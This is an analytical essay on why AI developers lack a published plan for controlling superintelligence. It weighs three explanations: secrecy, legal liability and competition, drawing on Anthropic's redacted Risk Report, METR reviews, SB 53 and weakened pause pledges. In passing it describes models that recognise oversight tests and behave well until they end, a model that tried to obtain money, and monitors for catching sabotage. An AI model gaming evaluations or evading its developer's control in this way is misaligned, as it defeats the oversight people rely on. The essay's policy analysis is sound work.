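Future models might also read the plan, because developers train them on text from the internet. A model that has read how its developer tests for hidden aims might recognise the test and behave well until it is over. Developers can try to filter out such text, but this is difficult. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a mechanism for excluding data from Anthropic's training repeatedly failed, and that some evaluations leaked into the training data.

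Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't share all its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It also worries about leaks from its own staff. Until July 2026, all employees with ordinary clearance could read its risk reports in full. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires it to show the full text to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions.

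If secrecy is the main reason the plans are missing, then the plans exist, and we would expect developers to publish them with the sensitive parts redacted, or at least to show them to outsiders who could vouch for them. MIRI's 2022 challenge offered to accept plans that were vague about anything sensitive. Secrecy also can't justify leaving out everything. A developer that wrote "we have no method for this step" would tell its rivals very little, since they have no method either.

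### Anthropic's redacted Risk Report

Anthropic has shown that a developer can publish a long and sensitive safety document. Its August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long and covers its models as of 15 July. Anthropic redacted parts of the report and gave the evaluators at METR a private version.

The public version contains much that Anthropic might have preferred to hide. The company uses filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, and the setting that switched off the filters also switched off logging. When Anthropic found out, it had a model search everything the contractors had typed. Staff then read the 62 flagged transcripts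 that hadn't come from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing, along with a sample of the others, and found no clear misuse. But the company wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. It also corrected its February report, which had called the risk from its models "very low", and now thinks the risk at the time was "low".

Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he wrote that Anthropic had revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. So neither secrecy nor embarrassment keeps Anthropic from admitting specific failures, at least past ones it has fixed.

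Anthropic withheld some things that it could probably have published. It had one of its own models, Mythos 5, compare a draft with internal documents, Slack channels and code, and it published the resulting review. The review criticised Anthropic for fully redacting an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, and suggested that it could have published a less detailed account. Mythos 5 wrote the review in 24 minutes and, as Anthropic's own product, is not an independent reviewer, but Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

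But the redactions can't be hiding much of a plan for superintelligence, because the report deals with present models. Anthropic gives more than 60 pages to the danger of misalignment and little more than one to a section called "Looking forward". Mowshowitz wished Anthropic had projected the risks from future models and said what it still needed to do about them.

Anthropic sets out its plans in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it publishes with redactions. The roadmap has goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It is the closest match to what we would expect if secrecy were the explanation, but its goals are near-term. In April, for instance, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had launched a set of "moonshot" security projects and finished an internal report on data retention, neither of which takes it far towards controlling a superintelligence.

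### What trusted outsiders have seen

A developer can let outsiders read a secret document and publish only their verdict. Apollo Research recommends this for judging whether a model is scheming, because a reviewer can make the developer's claims more credible without revealing anything sensitive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI tried a version of this and redactions rarely removed anything that mattered to METR's conclusions.

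Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report on a later, deeper study in which METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate is public, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

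This is good evidence that developers' secrecy is sincere, since data on how much AI speeds up research at a leading company would be very useful to its competitors. But it also shows that developers can let outsiders review information while keeping it secret, so a developer with a secret plan could have asked METR to read it and report whether it was any good.

One discrepancy is harder to explain by secrecy. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in the private version. There, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

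The number two matters because Anthropic's policy uses a doubling as a threshold. The company counts a model as "highly capable" if AI can replace all its researchers, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. In Anthropic's example, if effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year. Anthropic has extra duties for highly capable models. For instance, if it heavily redacts a report on one, it must have an outsider review the report.

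METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rival would gain almost nothing from knowing this, but it matters much more to somebody checking whether Anthropic has to follow its own rules. However, Anthropic let METR publish the criticism, which a company determined to hide the problem would have resisted.

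Outside review has limits as evidence, too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case on misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review, though it redacted nothing. METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. But METR's brief covered present models and the speed of research, and did not require Anthropic to produce a plan for superintelligence, so METR could have missed one.

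### Whether fuller private plans exist

Employees are better placed to know, since they can read the full Roadmap. In a risk update on an earlier model, Anthropic wrote that its Stress-Testing Team could also read the passages removed from the public version. Evan Hubinger leads that team, and his September post said Anthropic had no such plan yet. He was posting for himself, and a few executives might know something he doesn't. But a secret alignment plan would be of little use if the company kept it from the person whose job is to find flaws in its alignment work.

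Former employees of OpenAI have said similar things. Miles Brundage, who had advised the company on its readiness for AGI, wrote when he left in October 2024 that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, wrote in January 2025 that no developer had a solution to alignment. Confidentiality agreements might stop former employees from describing a private plan, but would hardly require them to say that no one had a solution. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise never to criticise it, so their silence before 2024 is less informative. It dropped the practice in May 2024, and Anthropic's policy rules out any agreement that would stop staff from raising safety concerns.

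Only Z.ai's answer fits the secrecy explanation fairly well, since the company reported an unpublished internal strategy. But it also called the solutions very uncertain, which doesn't sound like a finished plan it was protecting from rivals.

Developers also give up secrets when they have a reason to. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI released its record of how well its base models predict unseen text, measured on the company's own code. Competitors could use these figures to work out how fast OpenAI's training methods were improving. OpenAI published them while proposing shared limits on training, so it presumably thought the proposal was worth giving up the secret. A credible plan for controlling superintelligence would have helped its case with governments at least as much.

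Anthropic has a further reason to publish. Amodei calls its strategy a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt the safety innovations Anthropic publishes, and detailed analyses of the risks help the public supervise AI. If Anthropic knew how to control a superintelligence, keeping the method secret would defeat this strategy. Secrecy explains many of the redactions in developers' documents, but not the absence of even an outline. At Anthropic, the people who can read the redacted passages report that those passages contain no plan.

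### How a promise becomes a lawsuit

Lawyers might also object to publishing a plan because breaking its promises could expose the developer to legal liability. Suppose that in March a developer publishes a promise not to release any model until its monitors catch 99% of simulated sabotage attempts. In June a rival releases a better product, and the developer releases its own model with monitors that catch 95%. In August the model damages a customer's systems.

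1. A state attorney general could argue that the developer broke the safety rules it had published, which is illegal in California.
2. A consumer protection agency could argue that the promise had misled customers about what they were buying.
3. The customer could sue for negligence, and use the promise as evidence that the developer itself thought 99% was a reasonable level of care.
4. If the developer's shares fell, investors could sue over a misleading statement.

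A developer that had published no figure would have had much less trouble that summer. A developer's lawyers would therefore tell it to describe its monitoring in general terms and to call 99% a goal.

Lawyers would find an honest admission harder to advise on. If a developer wrote, "We have no reliable way to tell whether this model has hidden aims," it would be promising nothing, and customers couldn't complain that the statement deceived them. But the statement would also show that the developer knew about the danger and released the model anyway, which juries can punish severely. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford over a fire in a Pinto, after seeing evidence that the company knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million.

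Saying nothing can be just as legally risky. A manufacturer generally has to warn customers about dangers it knows of, and asbestos companies lost a great many lawsuits because they had not. Keeping quiet would not have protected Ford, because its problem was that it knew of a danger and failed to fix it. Its internal crash tests came out in the lawsuit anyway.

Secrecy and liability would lead companies to behave differently. A company that fears competitors will write a plan and keep it private, but one that fears lawsuits would rather not have the document at all, because a court can order it to hand over private papers. AI companies have reason to fear this, since the slide about a "god in a box" became public through litigation. But the fear evidently hasn't stopped their staff from writing damaging things down. Jan Leike wrote a worried internal memo in early 2025, Hubinger wrote for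 his colleagues that alignment was a hard, unsolved problem, and the private Risk Report contained doubts that the public one left out.

### What the law now demands

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most relevant law. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. These risks include a model evading its developer's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The framework must also cover models that the developer uses only internally and that might get around its oversight. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

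SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. A developer would run little risk of violating this ban by honestly reporting its doubts about controlling a superintelligence, and more by claiming that it could control one. It could also redact trade secrets and security details, as long as it described what kind of information it had removed and why.

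| Law | What it penalises | What it makes developers disclose | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Breaking one's own framework; misleading statements about catastrophic risk | A public framework; serious incidents, to the state | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
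| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Failing to assess and reduce systemic risks | Frameworks and model reports, mainly to the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| US consumer protection law | Unfair or deceptive practices | Whatever an investigation demands | Usually an order, with fines for breaking it | Investigations under way |
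| Negligence and product liability | Harm through lack of reasonable care | Warnings about known dangers | Damages, sometimes punitive | Few decided cases on AI |
| US securities law | False or misleading statements to investors | Material risks, in a prospectus | Investors' losses | Applies to Anthropic's share offering |

California's penalty is tiny for these companies. A $1 million fine is about one eighty-thousandth of what Anthropic raised in its share offering. The European fine is much more serious because 3% of turnover would be €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion.

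The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after agreeing to amendments that weakened it and brought it close to California's. Congress has been debating whether a federal law should override such state laws. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei arguing that it mostly should not, and that companies which comply with AI legislation should still be liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care. If a company were silent mainly because it feared lawsuits, its chief executive would be unlikely to ask Congress to preserve that liability.

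Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed it, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has refused. Signatories must assess loss of control as one of four named risks, and estimate when they will build a model that passes the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. A candid plan would include such an estimate, but the full documents go to the AI Office in confidence, and the public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. European officials may therefore know more about developers' expectations than voters do.

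In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims without an AI-specific law. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

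Members of Congress have also asked for information, though they have less power to compel answers. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered about security incidents, such as how one of its models tried to obtain money and how close it came to succeeding. A company that expects regulators to question its executives under oath has an obvious reason to be careful in letters. But these incidents had already happened and people were trying to establish who was at fault, whereas nobody can yet be at fault for an accident with a superintelligence.

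Securities law distinguishes silence from half-truth most sharply. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can sue under the main anti-fraud rule if omitting a fact made a company's statement misleading, but not merely because the company said nothing on a subject. With a prospectus, investors can also sue if the company left out something the law required it to include, generally without proving that it meant to deceive them. The usual legal protection for forecasts does not cover a company's first share offering.

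Anthropic's prospectus looks like the work of lawyers who know these rules. It is full of warnings, makes hardly any promises about the future, and admits that the company's models have already got into real systems. A company that describes a danger as merely possible when it has already happened risks being accused of misleading investors.

### What liability predicts

Together, these laws reward a developer for warning about danger and punish it for false reassurance or broken promises. A developer that followed its lawyers' advice would therefore publish many disclaimers and few firm commitments. It would not necessarily hide open problems, because admitting that it does not know how to align a superintelligence, and may never find out, works well as a disclaimer.

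If legal caution were the main influence on what developers publish, we would expect them to avoid firm commitments. We would also expect them to list open problems at length, because a warning that describes the actual danger usually protects a company better than a vague one. Developers' documents match the first prediction. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic describes the goals in its Roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and repeatedly says that it can't make guarantees. The documents match the second prediction less well. Anthropic's prospectus describes some of the dangers, but it does not connect them to particular future models or safeguards.

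Lawyers would have one good reason to object to such a list. If a developer names a defect in a product it is about to sell, plaintiffs can later use that admission as evidence, as they used Ford's internal documents in Pinto litigation. This could explain why admissions stay general when a release is near. It can't explain why developers don't publish open problems about systems they haven't built, since those systems have no customers and haven't injured anyone.

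American rules also restrict what a company may say while it is preparing to sell shares. That might be why Anthropic did not respond to Hubinger's post in September, but it can't explain the years before.

### Why the promises to pause got weaker

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped their promises to pause, which gives a chance to compare the explanations directly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the AI Safety Index's reviewers called the changes "moving the goalposts".

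| Developer | Earlier promise | Later position | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards (2024) | To delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead, or if every rival near that level has strong safety measures that it can't yet match (2026) | If careful developers pause alone, the least careful set the pace |
| OpenAI | To develop a model further only if safeguards kept its risk below "critical" (2023) | To halt at "Critical" until it has specified adequate safeguards; it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones (2025) | A rival's release can change the overall level of risk |
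| Google DeepMind | To put development or deployment on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards were not ready (2024) | Following its framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures (2025) | Safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers use them |
| Meta | To stop developing a model with a critical risk that it couldn't reduce (2025) | Weaker, according to the reviewers (2026) | None reported |

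The reviewers reported before OpenAI published its new safety framework in November 2026. Anthropic's wording was still current in December, when the company listed the July version of its policy as the latest (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic has also said that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and that it would strongly consider doing so.

The law doesn't explain most of these changes well. Google DeepMind made its change in February 2025 and OpenAI in April, months before California's governor signed SB 53 that September, though both could have anticipated regulation because the EU had already passed its AI Act. The law explains Anthropic's rewrite better, since it appeared on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after Californian developers became legally bound to follow their published frameworks. But Anthropic deals with SB 53's requirements in separate compliance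 documents, so a firm promise in its main policy would not automatically have become enforceable under that part of the law. A company worried about being sued over a promise would also normally delete it, whereas Anthropic replaced its promise with more specific ones that could still get it into legal trouble.

Competition explains the new wording much better. Three of the four developers made their commitments depend on what other developers do. This condition has no bearing on whether a court would enforce the commitments, but it matters a lot to a developer that fears falling behind competitors. Anthropic openly describes its change as a response to a collective action problem, in which every developer would be better off if all of them were careful, but one that is careful alone loses out. It admits that no developer has yet had to pause while rivals carried on, but considers this likely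 enough to prepare for.

A company can also use its competitors as an excuse, and some critics think the developers have. According to Axios, Future of Life Institute chair Max Tegmark said in the institute's press release that companies were "sprinting toward a cliff" while acknowledging the danger. Mowshowitz has a more specific complaint. The point of agreeing in advance to act when a model crosses a threshold is that the company then acts even if it would rather not. He now expects a developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold, though he thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions have looked good so far.

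He was writing about the Risk Report, in which Anthropic described a change to its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and now covers models that can substitute for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may already give such groups significant help but do not meet the new definition. Anthropic said the new wording matches the real danger more closely, which may be true, but a company that had met an inconvenient threshold would say the same.

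Competition can't be the whole explanation, though, because a promise to pause costs a developer nothing if it expects to have adequate safeguards in time. The expected cost of the promise is roughly:

expected cost = p × L

Here p is the chance that the safeguards won't be ready, and L is what the developer would lose by stopping while its rivals continued. Suppose L is $20 billion. If the developer thinks p is 5%, the promise costs it $1 billion on average. If it thinks p is 50%, the average cost is $10 billion. A developer confident about its safety research could afford to keep the promise however fierce the competition, and could use it to attract customers and staff.

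Anthropic's policy suggests that p is not small. The company writes that it can't yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then make that model safe. It has therefore stopped listing the controls that future models will need, and instead recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. Competition does not explain this change, because a developer that knew which safeguards would work could list them and still refuse to adopt them unless its competitors did too.

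Competition best explains why the promises became conditional. Technical doubt explains why the standards became vaguer and why the old promises looked so burdensome. Legal risk probably gave Anthropic a reason to write "goals" where it might once have written "commitments". Fear of looking unprepared could also have played a part, but none of these three explanations depends on it. Anthropic admitted in an official policy that it did not know what would make its future models safe, and gave that as a reason for promising less.
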